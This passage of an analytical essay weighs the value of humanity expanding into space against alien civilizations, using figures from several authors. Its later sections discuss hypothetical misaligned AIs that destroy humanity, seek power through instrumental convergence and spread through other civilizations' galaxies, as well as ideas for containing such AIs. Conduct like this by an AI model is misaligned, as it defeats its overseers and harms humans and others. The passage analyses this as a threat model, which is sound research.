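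He also puts the odds that many advanced alien species are conscious at between one in four and one in three, with a further one-in-four chance that his thinking about this contains a large mistake. He thinks consciousness is an accident of human evolution and that intelligence doesn't require it. He guesses that the most common kind of alien has no feelings but does things that people would still find worthwhile. Most alien territory would then be "pretty good" or "meh" by human standards. He gives almost no probability to the worst physically possible outcomes, whoever is in control.

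*What can we say about the cosmic host* raises a problem with the claim that only human-like values are complex enough to be worth much. The claim is true by definition if "complex" means "human-shaped", and otherwise people may be unable to recognize complexity in a mind very different from their own. The post mentions a 2025 talk in which the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith asked whether even a world of Locusts would be as bleak as their name suggests, since it might contain cooperation, truth-seeking and perhaps some appreciation of beauty. These points make a figure like one in 10,000 look overconfident, but they don't provide a better estimate.

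Soares also thinks that meeting aliens would make the future better, even though humans would end up with less space, because much of the value would come from contact between humans and aliens. The ratio *a/h* leaves out the value of this contact. That value is an extra reason to expand, since a civilization confined to one planet would have much less contact with others.

### When aliens lose control of their own AI

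Other civilizations may face the same danger from AI that Earth does. Let *q* be the part of alien-settled space that belongs to AIs which escaped their makers' control, and suppose that what these AIs do is worth nothing. If every other alien territory is as good as a successful human one, then

$$\frac{a}{h}=1-q.$$

Soares guesses that a third of technologically advanced species destroy themselves with misaligned AI, which would make *a/h* two thirds if those species' AIs take a third of the space. He expects aliens to do better than humans at avoiding this. Some may be more intelligent or better coordinated, and a species with a hive mind would have no internal race to build AI.

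Under mediocrity, *q* depends on humanity's own prospects. Suppose a typical civilization that goes ahead has a 50% chance of a good expansion, a 30% chance of losing control to an expanding AI, and a 20% chance of dying out with no successor. Extinct civilizations settle nothing, so AIs hold three eighths of the settled space and *a/h* is 0.625. With a 10% chance of a good expansion and a 90% chance of an AI takeover, *a/h* is 0.1. Anyone who thinks the risk on Earth is high because the problem is hard for everyone should therefore expect other civilizations to create less value, though someone who blames human failings, as Soares partly does, has less reason to expect this.

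Caution among aliens could lower the ratio further. If the most careful civilizations recognize the danger and never expand, the ones that do expand will be those that took the risk. If careful civilizations instead expand only once their AI is safe, the ratio rises.

Will Aldred, commenting on Buhler's post, notes that AI takeovers would also undo much of the effect of selection. Evolution and culture may push species towards similar values, but he expects the aims of misaligned AIs to vary much more. How much this lowers *a* depends on how good the aliens' values were to begin with. Each takeover destroys something nearly as good as a human future if their values are close to ours, but makes little difference if an alien-run galaxy is worth only a ten-thousandth of a human-run one.

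### Alien suffering

Alien settlement has so far been assumed to be at worst worthless, but it might be worse than empty space. In *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, Brauner and Grosse-Holz compare the preferences future agents might have with those we would hold after careful reflection. The agents might want what we would want, care about things that leave us indifferent, or value exactly what we would think bad. Brauner and Grosse-Holz consider the last very unlikely, because the range of possible preferences is vast and few are the exact opposite of ours.

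They are more worried about side effects. A civilization might create huge numbers of powerless beings to serve its purposes, such as digital minds to do its work or animals to help make planets habitable. If it did not care about them, their welfare would depend on how they happened to be made. Evolved animals may feel suffering more intensely than pleasure, and nobody knows whether digital minds would too.

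A small amount of concern for welfare could change the result. Suppose a civilization uses 10% of its resources on minds that work for it and whose lives are mildly bad, at −0.3 per unit, and 1% on minds it creates to be happy, at +1. The total is −0.02. If it uses 5% on happy minds instead of 1%, the total is +0.02. Brauner and Grosse-Holz expect agents to use more resources to create happiness than to create misery, and they conclude that human expansion is good on most views that care about welfare. But they think human descendants are more likely than aliens to share our considered values, so *a* could be negative even if *h* is positive.

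Brian Tomasik, who writes about reducing suffering and whom Riché quotes, thinks it plausible that humans are more compassionate than a random alien civilization would be, because humans value compassion highly and another species would probably put something else first. A rival species might also keep the peace through authoritarian rule or through loyalty limited to the group. But Tomasik also sees a risk from humans, because minds modelled on ours might contain more of what we count as suffering. Anthony DiGiovanni, whom Riché also quotes, adds that beings with unrelated values would tend to create less of both what we think bad and what we think good.

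A reader of Buhler's post describes how selection could favor civilizations that create suffering. If creating minds that suffer is the only way to reach the most advanced technology, civilizations that refuse to do it will lose out to those that are willing. If there are other ways, compassionate civilizations can use one of those. Nobody knows which is true, so the case for a negative *a* rests on possibilities, not on evidence about what aliens do.

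Pessimism about aliens can be a reason for human expansion, even for someone who would prefer an empty universe. Suppose she values a unit of space at −1 if humans settle it and −2 if aliens do. If humans don't settle it, its expected value is −2*f*, where *f* is the chance that aliens will. That is worse than −1 whenever *f* is above one half, so she should prefer human expansion if *f* is 84% and restraint if it is 30%. Brauner and Grosse-Holz conclude more generally that the possibility of other settlers should move pessimists towards preventing human extinction more than it moves optimists away from it.

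### By whose standard?

Two people who agree about everything aliens would do can still disagree about *a/h*. Moral realists think some moral claims are true whatever anyone believes, and some of them expect any sufficiently intelligent civilization to discover these truths. On that view, *a/h* is close to 1 for civilizations that keep control of their future, and might even exceed 1. In *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, Bostrom (2024) asks why our species, with its troubled history, should be a better judge of moral truth than much more advanced beings.

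Realism alone does not give this result. Aliens would also have to find the truth and care enough to act on it, and they might find it without caring enough. Buhler sees no reason why true values should do better in a race for territory than values that simply favour grabbing it. MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, also argues against expecting moral convergence. If he is right, that lowers *a*, but it may also lower *h*, because humanity's descendants could fail to converge on the truth too.

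Anti-realists think that no standard of value exists outside minds, so a person can only judge alien futures by values that she holds or would come to hold. Humans are more likely than aliens to share those values, which Finnveden gives as a reason to expect less from aliens, though he adds that goals might converge to some extent. If she cares only about happiness, any civilization of happy minds could create what she values, but if she cares about the full range of human concerns, her ratio may be closer to Soares's. Soares argues that this isn't narrow-minded, because caring about strange beings for their own sake is itself a human value and doesn't require treating every use of a galaxy as equally good.

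A third position is to favour humanity, much as parents favour their own children. The extreme version gives alien lives no weight, so *a/h* is 0. A milder version might count them a tenth as much as human lives. But people who favour humanity often care most about the humans alive now. That raises the value of a safe civilization on Earth relative to any settled galaxy, so partiality can favour restraint even though it lowers *a/h*.

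The figures in the table are illustrative. They use a recovery fraction of 84% and, where relevant, Soares's guess that a third of civilizations lose control to AI.

| Assumption | *a/h* | Value lost if Earth stays home |
|---|---|---|
| Civilizations that keep control find the moral truth and act on it | 0.67 | 44% |
| Only conscious welfare counts, and three in ten civilizations are conscious | 0.2 | 83% |
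| The full range of human values counts, with two hundredfold drops | 0.0001 | 99.99% |
| Only humans and their successors count | 0 | 100% |
| Alien settlement contains more bad than good | −0.2 | 117% |

Someone torn between these views cannot simply average the ratios, because the result depends on which unit she holds fixed. Suppose she is evenly split between the first row and the third. If she treats a human-run galaxy as worth the same on both views, the average of *a/h* is about one third. If she instead treats an *alien-run* galaxy as worth the same on both, a human-run one is worth 1.5 times as much on the first view and 10,000 times as much on the third. The average is about 5,000, which makes *a/h* about 0.0002. Neither moral view settles which unit to hold fixed. This is a version of what philosophers call the two-envelopes problem, so a figure such as "one third, to allow for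 uncertainty" rests on a large hidden assumption, that a human-run galaxy is worth the same on both views.

### Taking space and leaving it empty

The calculations so far count a galaxy that Earth takes from others as a loss of *a*, and one that nobody ever settles as a loss of *h*. Many people think the two also differ morally, because harming someone is worse than failing to provide a benefit of the same size. For example, breaking a stranger's arm is worse than declining to pay for an operation on an arm that is already broken.

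Suppose taking value from others counts *k* times as much as failing to create it. Settling Earth's share then has a moral value of $S(h-kfa)$. With *f* at 84% and *a/h* at two thirds, this is negative once *k* is above 1.8, so someone who thinks taking value is twice as bad as failing to create it should not settle the space. The threshold for *k* rises to about 6 if *a/h* is 0.2, and to about 12,000 if *a/h* is 0.0001. The distinction between taking value and failing to create it therefore matters most to people who place a high value on what aliens would create.

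Settling empty space does not obviously take anything from anyone. Driving aliens out of galaxies they already inhabit would clearly harm them, but Earth's share contains only places that Earth would reach first. Another civilization might lose the chance to settle those places later, and its members could have a complaint if they will exist whatever Earth does, even if they have not been born yet. But most of the people who would have lived in the lost galaxies will exist only if Earth leaves the space free. Someone who thinks that failing to create a person wrongs nobody will conclude that these people are not wronged. A total utilitarian will count the loss in full, but will see no additional wrong in taking the space from another civilization.

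A young planet on which intelligent life would have evolved raises the same issue. Settlers who arrive early could stop that civilization from ever arising without harming anyone who exists, except any animals already living there. If they arrive after simple tool-users have appeared, they face beings with lives and plans of their own. An expanding civilization that cared about this could leave such planets alone and lose little, since they would be a tiny part of its territory.

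Humans might claim the space because they got there first. People often accept such claims for unowned land, but the philosopher John Locke required the first user to leave enough, and as good, for others. In a sparse universe, humans could take a great deal and still meet this condition, because nobody else would reach much of the space. In a crowded universe, every galaxy humans take is one a neighbour would have used. Being first is also partly luck, since it depends on how quickly intelligent life evolved.

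Soares thinks fairness may turn out to be one of the things humans value most, and that aliens getting their fair share could be part of what makes a future good. Yet if humans held three times as much space as a neighbour, he would not give up a third of it to make the holdings equal, because he thinks too much value would be lost. A realist who expected the neighbour to use the space just as well would not have that reason to refuse.

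### A cosmic host

Rules about who may take what might already exist. Bostrom uses "cosmic host" to mean whatever beings' preferences and agreements dominate on the largest scale. They could be civilizations that span galaxies, superintelligences, the makers of a simulation we live in, or gods. He thinks such a host probably exists, mainly because the universe may be infinite or our world may be a simulation. He says it is arguably unlikely that the observable universe contains other civilizations, but his argument doesn't require a host to be nearby. A host could therefore exist even if none of its members could ever settle Earth's share of the universe.

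Bostrom argues that if the host has norms, newcomers have moral and prudential reasons to respect them, just as a guest follows the rules of the house even if they seem odd. On some views, the host's norms might even be part of morality itself. Bostrom lists several ways to divide influence over the norms, such as one vote per civilization, one vote per unit of energy, or extra votes for those who came first, and warns newcomers against insisting on whichever they like best. A civilization's claim to influence based on arriving first might therefore count for little.

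Humanity could heed this call for humility and still expand into space. Bostrom thinks the host might want humanity to build superintelligence, as long as it becomes a cooperative neighbour, because humans alone can neither work out the norms nor do much to uphold them. He expects the host to mind a short pause much less than a delay that might become permanent. He also thinks the host would prefer newcomers whose goals can be satisfied with limited space, and he sees human values as fairly close to that. Most people would rather have one galaxy for certain than a 1% chance of a hundred. If human values are like this, humans could leave a great deal of space to others and lose little that they care about, and value would not rise in proportion to territory, contrary to what the case for astronomical waste assumes.

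*What can we say about the cosmic host* questions each step of the argument. The civilizations have to be rational in some sense we would recognize, be able to coordinate over immense distances, and care about what happens far away. Their preferences must also give us a reason to comply, and a superintelligence must be able to discover them. Messages between distant civilizations could take millions of years, which makes bargaining and enforcement difficult. The post argues that a rule one side can impose with almost no effort is domination, which gives the weaker side a prudential reason to obey, but not necessarily a moral one. Some advanced civilizations might also be dormant or indifferent to the rest of the universe, in which case the host would represent only some of them.

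Civilizations that never meet might still arrive at shared norms if each expects others who reason alike to make the same choice. This idea, called evidential cooperation in large worlds, works only to the extent that their reasoning is similar. A follow-up project, *ECL pilled models write constitutions for ASI*, explores how current language models reason about such norms. Early results in the first post suggest that models from different families differ in their leanings, and that most keep human-centred values even when their written principles support other values. The samples are small, and we can learn very little about aliens from models trained on human writing.

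The 2026 critique also suggests some norms that cooperative civilizations might share, including impartial concern for all beings that matter morally, priority for preventing extreme suffering, and a preference for reversible choices. A preference for reversible choices would count against launching probes that nobody can recall and against permanently giving up space settlement, but not against delaying it.

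## What happens when expanding civilizations meet, or reach one that stayed home?

The estimates of Earth's share assume that whoever reaches a galaxy first keeps it. If latecomers could take galaxies by force, Earth's descendants might lose much of their share, or gain some of a neighbour's. A civilization that stayed home would also have to deal with whoever eventually arrived.

### Attack and defence between galaxies

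The philosopher Émile Torres, then publishing as Phil Torres, argues in *Why We Should Think Twice About Colonizing Space* (Nautilus, 2018) that settling space would probably lead to war. Torres assumes there are no advanced aliens and writes about humanity's descendants, who would grow apart as they settled different worlds. But the argument applies at least as well to civilizations with no shared origin. Civilizations that cannot tell what the other intends will build defences, and each may mistake the other's defences for preparations to attack. A government can keep the peace between suspicious neighbours on Earth, but one spread over many light years could not respond in time. Threats of retaliation would also fail, because a victim might not know which of billions of civilizations had struck, and because weapons have often outmatched defences. Even a peaceful civilization might then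 strike first, for fear that its neighbour would.

Milan Ćirković replies in *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity* that distance favours the defender. Defenders have their industry and supplies nearby, know their own territory and can quickly concentrate their forces. If they are losing, they can destroy much of what the attacker came for. Ćirković also doubts that the galaxy-destroying weapons Torres mentions are possible. Pulling the Milky Way's stars apart would take at least tens of millions of years and the energy equivalent of the entire mass of more than 3,000 suns. Finally, he argues that anyone who wants resources can find undefended stars elsewhere, but this argument fails once civilizations have settled everything within reach.

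Sandberg, in *Game Theory of Cooperating w. Extraterrestrial Intelligence & Future Civilizations*, agrees with Torres that mutually assured destruction doesn't work at large enough scales. He expects other things to prevent war, including near-equal technology, the defender's advantage and scorched earth (destroying one's own resources before an attacker can capture them). If a defender can reliably do this, an attacker can gain nothing except the defender's ruin.

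The AI researcher Beren Millidge (2025) works through a war between the Milky Way and the Andromeda galaxy, 2.5 million light years away, in which each side controls the energy of its whole galaxy. Lasers on that scale could blow Earth apart within milliseconds, without warning. But the attacker would see targets as they were 2.5 million years ago, and the beam would take another 2.5 million years to arrive. It could hit stars and planets, whose orbits are predictable, but habitats that changed course at random could be almost anywhere by then. Projectiles could steer towards such habitats, but at 90% of light speed they would give a defender who saw the launch more than 250,000 years of warning, and nudging one off course takes far less energy than launching it. Invasion ships would have to brake for thousands of years in full view. Millidge concludes that a prepared defender would lose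 far less than the attacker used.

To gain this safety, defenders would have to scatter into billions of moving habitats, treat anything built around a star as expendable and give up the dense computing centres where minds could think fastest. They would have to do this before any threat appeared, because a laser attack would arrive without warning. A galaxy might therefore hold less value than it could in a universe without neighbours, even if no war ever came.

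Millidge allows for two exceptions. One is an attacker who wants the defender gone no matter what the attacker loses. In *Anders Sandberg on war in space, whether civilizations age*, Sandberg gives the example of a civilization that cares only about reducing suffering and has a neighbour that causes a lot of it. The other exception is a defender that is young or careless. Each side settles the galaxies along a border last, so some settlements there would be young when the two sides met. But in a territory 500 million light years in radius, the outermost ten million light years contain only about 6% of the volume, and losing all of that would hardly change the estimates of Earth's share.

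A more speculative danger is vacuum decay. If empty space is not in its most stable state, an event could start a bubble of destruction that spreads at the speed of light. Ćirković calls the premise pure speculation. Sandberg considers even this a local problem, because the expansion of the universe limits how far each bubble can spread. But in *Replicating and extending the grabby aliens model*, Cook calculates for one set of assumptions that if one young civilization in a thousand set off a bubble, the bubbles would eventually destroy about half of all space. A civilization might also start a bubble deliberately, as a scorched-earth tactic.

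The case for defence is good, but it rests on known physics and a few essays, and it applies only to well-prepared civilizations of similar strength in different galaxies. It is reasonable to assume that such civilizations would keep whatever they settle first.

### War and trade in Cook's model

Cook uses two toy models to ask how contact would change the weight a decision-maker should give to a crowded universe. Both use anthropic decision theory (ADT).

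In the conflict model, there is a probability *w* that all the civilizations in a light cone fight over the whole of it. Each one's chance of winning is proportional to the territory it would have held in peace. The winner gets the largest volume it could have reached with no rivals, and the others lose everything. Let *S* be a civilization's peacetime territory and *V* its largest possible one, both as fractions of the light cone, and let σ be the fraction of all space that civilizations settle. Its expected territory is then

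$$(1-w)\,S + w\,\frac{S}{\sigma}\,V.$$

Suppose ten equal civilizations that travel at 80% of light speed fill a light cone. In peace, each holds a tenth of it. In war, each has a one-in-ten chance of winning about 51%, the most anyone can reach at that speed, so its expected territory falls from 10% to about 5%.

War therefore makes crowded worlds less important to a total utilitarian. Cook finds that if war is likely enough, a total utilitarian should act as if there were no other civilizations. Halving the expected territory doesn't fully explain this, because without war a total utilitarian gives worlds where humans are alone a weight of only 0.2%. The reversal seems to come from dividing by σ, which also makes an average utilitarian discount crowded worlds. *S*/σ is a valid probability of winning in a crowded universe, but if there is only one civilization per hundred light cones, it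 equals 100, which can't be a probability. Capping it at 1 would raise the weight on being alone only to about 0.4% at this speed, even if war were certain. The model shows that war wastes resources, but it only weakly supports ignoring crowded worlds.

In the trade model, a civilization run by average utilitarians can pay others to improve lives in their territory. For example, a neighbour that experiments on minds without caring whether they suffer might accept a small payment to use anaesthetic. Spending one unit of resources this way improves *x* times as many lives as spending it at home, so the trade is worthwhile whenever *x* is above 1. Cook draws *x* from an exponential distribution. In one version, *x* is above 1 for 37% of possible trades and at least 2 for 14%. In a more generous version, the figures are 90% and 82%, and *x* averages 11 among the worthwhile trades.

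More neighbours mean more trades, so an average utilitarian who expects very good terms should act as if the universe is crowded. A total utilitarian already has reasons to do so, and trade strengthens them. Cook assumes, however, that the neighbours don't use what they receive to change anyone's welfare, which an average utilitarian would care about. Distance also limits trade. Sandberg expects that raw materials won't be worth shipping, so civilizations would have to exchange information or services. They also couldn't carry out both sides of a deal at the same time, which makes deals harder to agree on.

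### How much new conflict Earth would create

Someone who thinks war is terrible whoever fights it might want Earth to stay home so that there is one fewer possible combatant. Finnveden's simulation gives a rough idea of how much this would achieve. About 1.7% of the space that Earth could reach is space that exactly one other civilization would also reach. If Earth expands, these places have two possible claimants instead of one. (By coincidence, about the same amount of space would stay empty if Earth did not expand, but these are different places.)

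Far more space is open to dispute. Others would eventually arrive at 64% of the space that Earth reached first, and might want to take it. Earth's descendants might want the roughly 95% of their reachable universe that others had settled before them. But most of this space would have several possible claimants even without Earth, so on this measure restraint would prevent few conflicts. Earth's arrival could still make an existing dispute worse or help settle it.

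### What is at stake before and after contact

In *What Is At Stake?*, Hanson argues that the universe will contain plenty of advanced creatures whatever humans do, and that human choices affect two other things. The first is what our descendants experience before they meet aliens, which he expects to happen in about a billion years, give or take a factor of ten. The second is how much we influence the mix of cultures afterwards, when hundreds of civilizations or more may learn from each other. He thinks humans should try to become worth imitating as well as to survive.

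A civilization that stayed home would lose almost all of the value it could have created before meeting others. It would have one planet for that billion years instead of a territory that grew to many thousands of galaxies. On Hanson's assumptions, other civilizations would still be on their way, so they couldn't use that territory in its place during this time. They could still use most of the matter and energy when they arrived, so staying home would mainly delay the use of those resources.

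If defenders have the advantage, Earth's descendants could also keep their galaxies and many of their values long after meeting other civilizations. Hanson's billion years would then understate what expansion offers them. That figure is a better measure if cultures blend after contact, which could happen without a war.

The loss of influence is harder to estimate. A single planet would have practically none if influence depends on territory, but sending ideas takes fewer resources than sending settlers. Humanity could stay on Earth and broadcast its literature, science and moral arguments, or leave archives for visitors to find. Independent civilizations may also be rare enough to interest anyone who finds one. Cook suggests that expanding civilizations might simulate others' histories to learn what kinds of neighbours they could meet, which would give them a reason to study Earth, though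 not necessarily to imitate it. By staying home, humanity would therefore lose a smaller share of its possible influence than of its possible territory, but it would have little power to bargain with a neighbour that ignored it.

### When visitors reach a restrained Earth

The defender's advantage would not protect a civilization confined to Earth, because a planet is a fixed target and the visitors would have far better technology. Rob Wiblin, discussing Millidge's analysis, points out that Earth's life has been visible from other galaxies for a very long time and nobody has destroyed it. He takes this as evidence that no hostile galaxy-wide civilization is nearby. The strength of this evidence depends on one's approach to anthropic reasoning, since nobody would be here to notice if Earth's life had been destroyed. It is also weak evidence about civilizations that are still hundreds of millions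 of light years away.

Lane argues in *Self-Preservation and Information* that alien civilizations would seek to preserve themselves and acquire resources, whatever else they wanted. A restrained Earth would pose little threat to them, though they might worry that the restraint wouldn't last. Earth would also offer them very little, since it has about three millionths of the sun's mass and receives about half a billionth of its light. Visitors who cared even slightly about humans would give up almost nothing by leaving them the planet and its sunlight. If they didn't care, they might enclose the sun to collect its energy, and Earth would freeze as a side effect.

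They could also absorb humanity, which might restore the technology and access to space that humans had given up. Ćirković also considers an Earth surrounded by friendly aliens and protected as a kind of zoo or nature reserve. He notes that this would still be an existential catastrophe in Bostrom's sense, though someone less attached to human achievement might welcome a peaceful galaxy run by others. Against Torres, he argues that staying home leaves Earth defenceless against any aliens who exist if spacefaring civilizations are as violent as Torres fears, and loses its main justification if they are not.

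Visitors might arrive too late to find anyone. Earth will stay habitable for only about another billion years unless people intervene, for example by shading it from the brightening sun. Ignoring the expansion of space, a neighbour takes twice as long to reach a civilization that stays put as to meet one that comes towards it at the same speed. On that basis, in Hanson's model with a power of 6 and expansion at half the speed of light, the middle half of arrivals fall between 1 and 4.4 billion years from now, so only about a quarter happen within the next billion years. With a power of 12 and expansion at three quarters of the speed of light, the range is 0.4 to 1.8 billion years.

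This puts a rough cap on *e*, the total value of a civilization that stays on Earth. The sun or a hostile visitor eventually ends that civilization, unless humans or friendly visitors keep the planet habitable for longer. The resulting changes in *e* are small compared with the value of settled galaxies. The earlier estimate of $10^{17}$ lives assumed a full billion years. If visitors destroyed the civilization after 400 million years, the total would fall to $4\times10^{16}$, and $e/(Sh)$ would fall from $10^{-18}$ to $4\times10^{-19}$. If a sunshade kept Earth habitable for five billion years instead, the ratio would rise to $5\times10^{-18}$.

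How visitors would treat Earth could matter more as evidence about *a*, the value per unit of space under other civilizations. Visitors who wouldn't give up half a billionth of one star's light to save an inhabited planet would probably not take much care of powerless beings elsewhere. So if staying home ended badly for people on Earth, the galaxies they had left to others would probably be worth less too.

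## What would a misaligned AI spreading from Earth take from others?

If humanity goes extinct or chooses not to expand, neighbouring alien civilizations can still use the galaxies around Earth. They lose that chance if a misaligned AI displaces humanity and spreads through those galaxies, which makes this catastrophe worse than extinction if the aliens' future would have been worth having.

| What happens on Earth | Value of Earth's share | What others get from it |
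|---|---|---|
| Good expansion | *Sh* | Nothing |
| Permanent restraint | *fSa* | *fSa* |
| Extinction without a successor | *fSa* | *fSa* |
| Expanding misaligned AI | *Sm* | Nothing |

Here *m* is the value per unit of space under the AI. Other civilizations do equally badly in the top and bottom rows. If humans and the AI would settle the same galaxies, others lose *fSa* either way, but a good human future creates *Sh* of value in those galaxies, while the AI may create none.

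In Finnveden's simulation, an average of about 3% of the reachable universe is space that Earth would reach first and that other civilizations would settle if Earth did not. Ord counts roughly 10 billion galaxies within reach at 80% of light speed, so the AI would deprive others of about 300 million galaxies.

### Would such an AI spread?

Cook's model treats an AI that destroys its makers and then expands as an expanding civilization like any other. The usual reason to expect this behaviour is instrumental convergence, the idea that some goals are useful for achieving almost any other goal. The standard list of such goals includes resources, information, greater intelligence and keeping one's options open. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) explains that instrumental convergence would let us predict something about a minimally rational agent even if we knew nothing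 about what it ultimately wants. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) cites Bostrom's example of an AI that converts first the Earth and then more and more of the universe into paperclips, because making them is its only goal. It adds that an AI would get its resources in whatever way took the least effort. Taking galaxies with no owner to defend them might require little effort.

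*Reframing AGI Confrontation with Off Earth Autonomy* (2026) summarizes mathematical results behind the idea. These results concern agents that move step by step through a set of possible situations. Under certain conditions, the best strategies for most goals tend to preserve options and gain control. Later work extends this to imperfect, trained agents under simplifying assumptions. The paper also questions treating Earth as the main arena. If an AI found it easier to leave for space than to fight over one planet, people might survive, but other civilizations would still lose Earth's share.

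*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) argues that even if power would help an AI, it does not follow that the AI will pursue it. Bostrom's definition of convergence assumes that it does follow. Money from a bank robbery would help most people with most of their plans, but that does not mean they would rob a bank if they could get away with it. This is a good objection to predicting takeover from the usefulness of power alone. It has less force once an AI has displaced humanity, because that AI has already shown that it will take what it wants at others' expense. Even then, its goals might concern only Earth or be easy to satisfy.

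An AI might also be unable to spread. Riché points out that destroying humanity takes less ability than surviving without it. Intellectual work alone might be enough to kill everyone, but an AI without human workers needs machines that can run power plants and make computer chips. If companies automate intellectual work first, there could be a period when AIs can kill everyone but can't sustain themselves afterward. Developers may also train early AIs to have little impact and to care little about their own survival, and some effects of that training could persist in an otherwise misaligned AI. Riché's calculations assume that half of misaligned AIs would lead to expansion. That figure is a placeholder, but one close to 100% seems wrong. If the AI shuts down soon after humanity does, the result is extinction without a successor, and neighbouring civilizations can still come.

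### What others would lose

Most of the loss is space that others would have reached later. Soares considers a case where the nearest aliens are 500 million light years away, so Earth's share is a sphere about 250 million light years in radius. At the galaxy density in Hanson and colleagues' paper, that sphere contains roughly 140,000 galaxies. Soares writes that if humanity destroyed itself, the stellar fuel within 500 million light years would go entirely to waste. That seems too pessimistic. If we ignore cosmic expansion, those aliens, travelling at 80% of light speed, would reach Earth in about 625 million years, when most of today's stars would still be shining. They would lose these galaxies for good only if something from Earth had taken them.

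The AI could also prevent new civilizations from arising, as grabby civilizations do in *A Simple Model of Grabby Aliens* (2021), the first version of Hanson and colleagues' paper. Adding all of these lost civilizations to *fSa* would count some of them twice. Finnveden's simulation counts a galaxy as recovered whether its settlers come from far away or from a planet inside Earth's share, so *f* already includes the expanding civilizations that would have started inside that share.

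Quiet civilizations are a separate loss, though a small one to a total utilitarian. Bostrom's lower estimate of $10^{35}$ future lives, spread over 20 billion galaxies, comes to $5\times10^{24}$ lives per galaxy. A civilization that stayed on its planet and had $10^{17}$ lives would have about a fifty-millionth as many. Their loss matters far more to someone who thinks taking a future from others is worse than failing to create one.

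The 64% figure may understate what others would lose, because Finnveden's simulation leaves out civilizations that arise very late. It ends 60 billion years after the Big Bang, and its civilizations appear within eight billion years of their planet's formation. If planets around red dwarfs can produce civilizations trillions of years from now, some of the galaxies that the simulation leaves empty would eventually have inhabitants of their own. By then, cosmic expansion would confine each civilization to its own group of galaxies, but it could still fill that group unless an AI had already occupied those galaxies or burned their fuel.

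An AI could expand without sterilizing everything it reached. In *Silent cosmic rulers*, Vinding (2024) contrasts grabby aliens with "quiet expansionist" aliens, which also spread widely. An AI that spread quietly might leave young planets alone, but one whose goal was to use as much matter as possible would have no reason to.

Finally, the AI could harm existing civilizations by conquering their territory. If both sides were equally advanced and well prepared, the defender would probably win, and Soares expects such civilizations to trade because war would waste so much. But on Finnveden's figures, others would already hold about 95% of the reachable universe when probes from Earth arrived, so conquering just 3% of that territory would roughly double the loss to others. A 3% chance of conquering all of it would roughly double the expected loss.

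Less advanced civilizations could not defend themselves against a misaligned AI from Earth. Soares gives odds of four to one that a humanity without superintelligence would eventually fall to aliens or to an AI that aliens had built. The same reasoning applies to any species near Earth that has permanently chosen not to build superintelligence, since that choice would protect it from its own AI but leave it helpless against ours.

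An AI might also spread faster than people would, since it would not need to carry living passengers or wait for anyone's agreement. Suppose Earth's neighbours on a line start at the same time as Earth and travel at 80% of light speed. People leaving Earth at 50% of light speed would get 38% of the way to each neighbour before meeting them, while an AI travelling at 80% would get halfway. If the neighbours are close enough that they would have settled the extra space themselves, the AI takes all of it from them. A faster AI could also reach farther, which takes nothing from other civilizations in directions where nobody else is coming. The difference between people and AI may be small, though, because people would probably send light automated probes too.

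More speculatively, an AI might harm other civilizations without travelling to them. *Extraterrestrial Artificial Intelligence* (Naudé, 2023) describes a scenario in which a hostile alien AI broadcasts code that takes over any civilization that runs it. An AI on Earth could try the same, but nobody knows whether such an attack is possible.

### What preventing each catastrophe is worth

A good expansion gains $S(h-fa)$ if it replaces extinction and $S(h-m)$ if it replaces an expanding AI. Finnveden's comparison uses his recovery fraction of 64%, and the table assumes that the AI's activities are worth nothing. Both gains are given as percentages of *Sh*, the value of preventing either catastrophe if there were no other civilizations.

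| Value of alien settlement | Preventing extinction | Preventing an expanding AI | Ratio of AI to extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| As good as a human future (*a* = *h*) | 36% | 100% | 2.8 |
| Half as good | 68% | 100% | 1.5 |
| Worthless | 100% | 100% | 1 |
| As bad as a human future is good (*a* = −*h*) | 164% | 100% | 0.6 |

Earth's share multiplies both values, so it doesn't affect the ratio if *f* stays the same. If aliens would use space as well as humans, preventing an expanding AI is about three times as valuable as preventing extinction. The order reverses in the bottom row, where a worthless AI is better than an empty Earth because it keeps galaxies away from civilizations that would do harm with them.

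The ratio is sensitive to *f*. When *a* equals *h*, Finnveden's later range of 30% to 95% for *f* gives ratios from 1.4 to 20. The ratio also depends on whether the AI would spread. If there is only a 50% chance that it would, the value of preventing an AI catastrophe in the top row falls from 100% to 68%, which is about 1.9 times the value of preventing extinction.

People who see little value in alien lives may still have a reason to care whether an AI from Earth takes space from other civilizations. According to the logic of evidential cooperation, a civilization that works to prevent its own AI from doing this has some evidence that others are doing the same. *Cosmic AI safety* argues more broadly that AI safety should give more weight to civilizations beyond Earth. It grants that any influence on them is speculative, but argues that the combined probability of having some influence is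 not negligible.

### Riché's version

Riché draws the stronger conclusion that preventing extinction has only a quarter of the value it would have in an empty universe. He guesses that aliens would create 90% as much value per unit of space as whatever might spread from Earth, and multiplies this by his 84% recovery fraction to estimate that aliens would make up for roughly 75% of the value lost.

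"Whatever might spread from Earth" includes misaligned AIs. In Riché's optimistic scenario, two thirds of the futures in which something spreads from Earth are good, so *fa* is half of *h*. The table gives the value of moving probability from one outcome to another, on a scale where turning an expanding AI into a good expansion is worth 1.

| Change | Nobody else exists | Riché's figures |
|---|---|---|
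| From extinction to whatever might spread from Earth | 0.67 | 0.17 |
| From an expanding AI to one that never spreads | 0 | 0.50 |
| From an expanding AI to a good expansion | 1 | 1 |

The middle row describes what Riché calls "Plan B". Developers who fail to make an AI safe might still make it less likely to spread. For example, they could first train it on goals that give it no reason to expand, and replace those goals later if the AI proved to be under their control. In a universe with no other civilizations, this would do nothing for the distant future. But on Riché's figures, Plan B is worth three times as much as preventing extinction and half as much as making the AI safe.

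These results assume that a civilization's choice counts for all of its exact copies, that neighbouring civilizations do not make the same choice, that value is proportional to resources, and that a misaligned AI's future is worth nothing. They also assume that aliens lose control of AI about as often as humans do. In Riché's pessimistic scenario, only 2% of the futures that spread from Earth are good, and he supposes that alien futures are hardly any better. Plan B is then worth only 0.015, because alien futures hold almost no value to protect.

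Suppose aliens are much better than humans at keeping control of AI, so that escaped AIs hold only a third of alien territory and the rest is as good as a human future. With 84% recovery, *fa* is 0.56*h*. Preventing extinction would then lower the expected value of Earth's share unless at least 56% of the futures that spread from Earth were good. Riché mentions efforts to contain early, weak AIs as a possible example. These might mostly prevent disasters in which the AI kills everyone and then dies out itself, and so leave people alive to build a stronger AI that spreads. He thinks it unlikely that this would make such work harmful overall.

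Neglecting extinction on these grounds would be a mistake. The calculation leaves out everyone alive today, and it multiplies guesses about alien numbers, alien values and human competence. It also treats the chance of a good outcome as fixed, although survivors could improve it and would have plenty of time to do so if they were willing to wait.

### If the AI's own future has value

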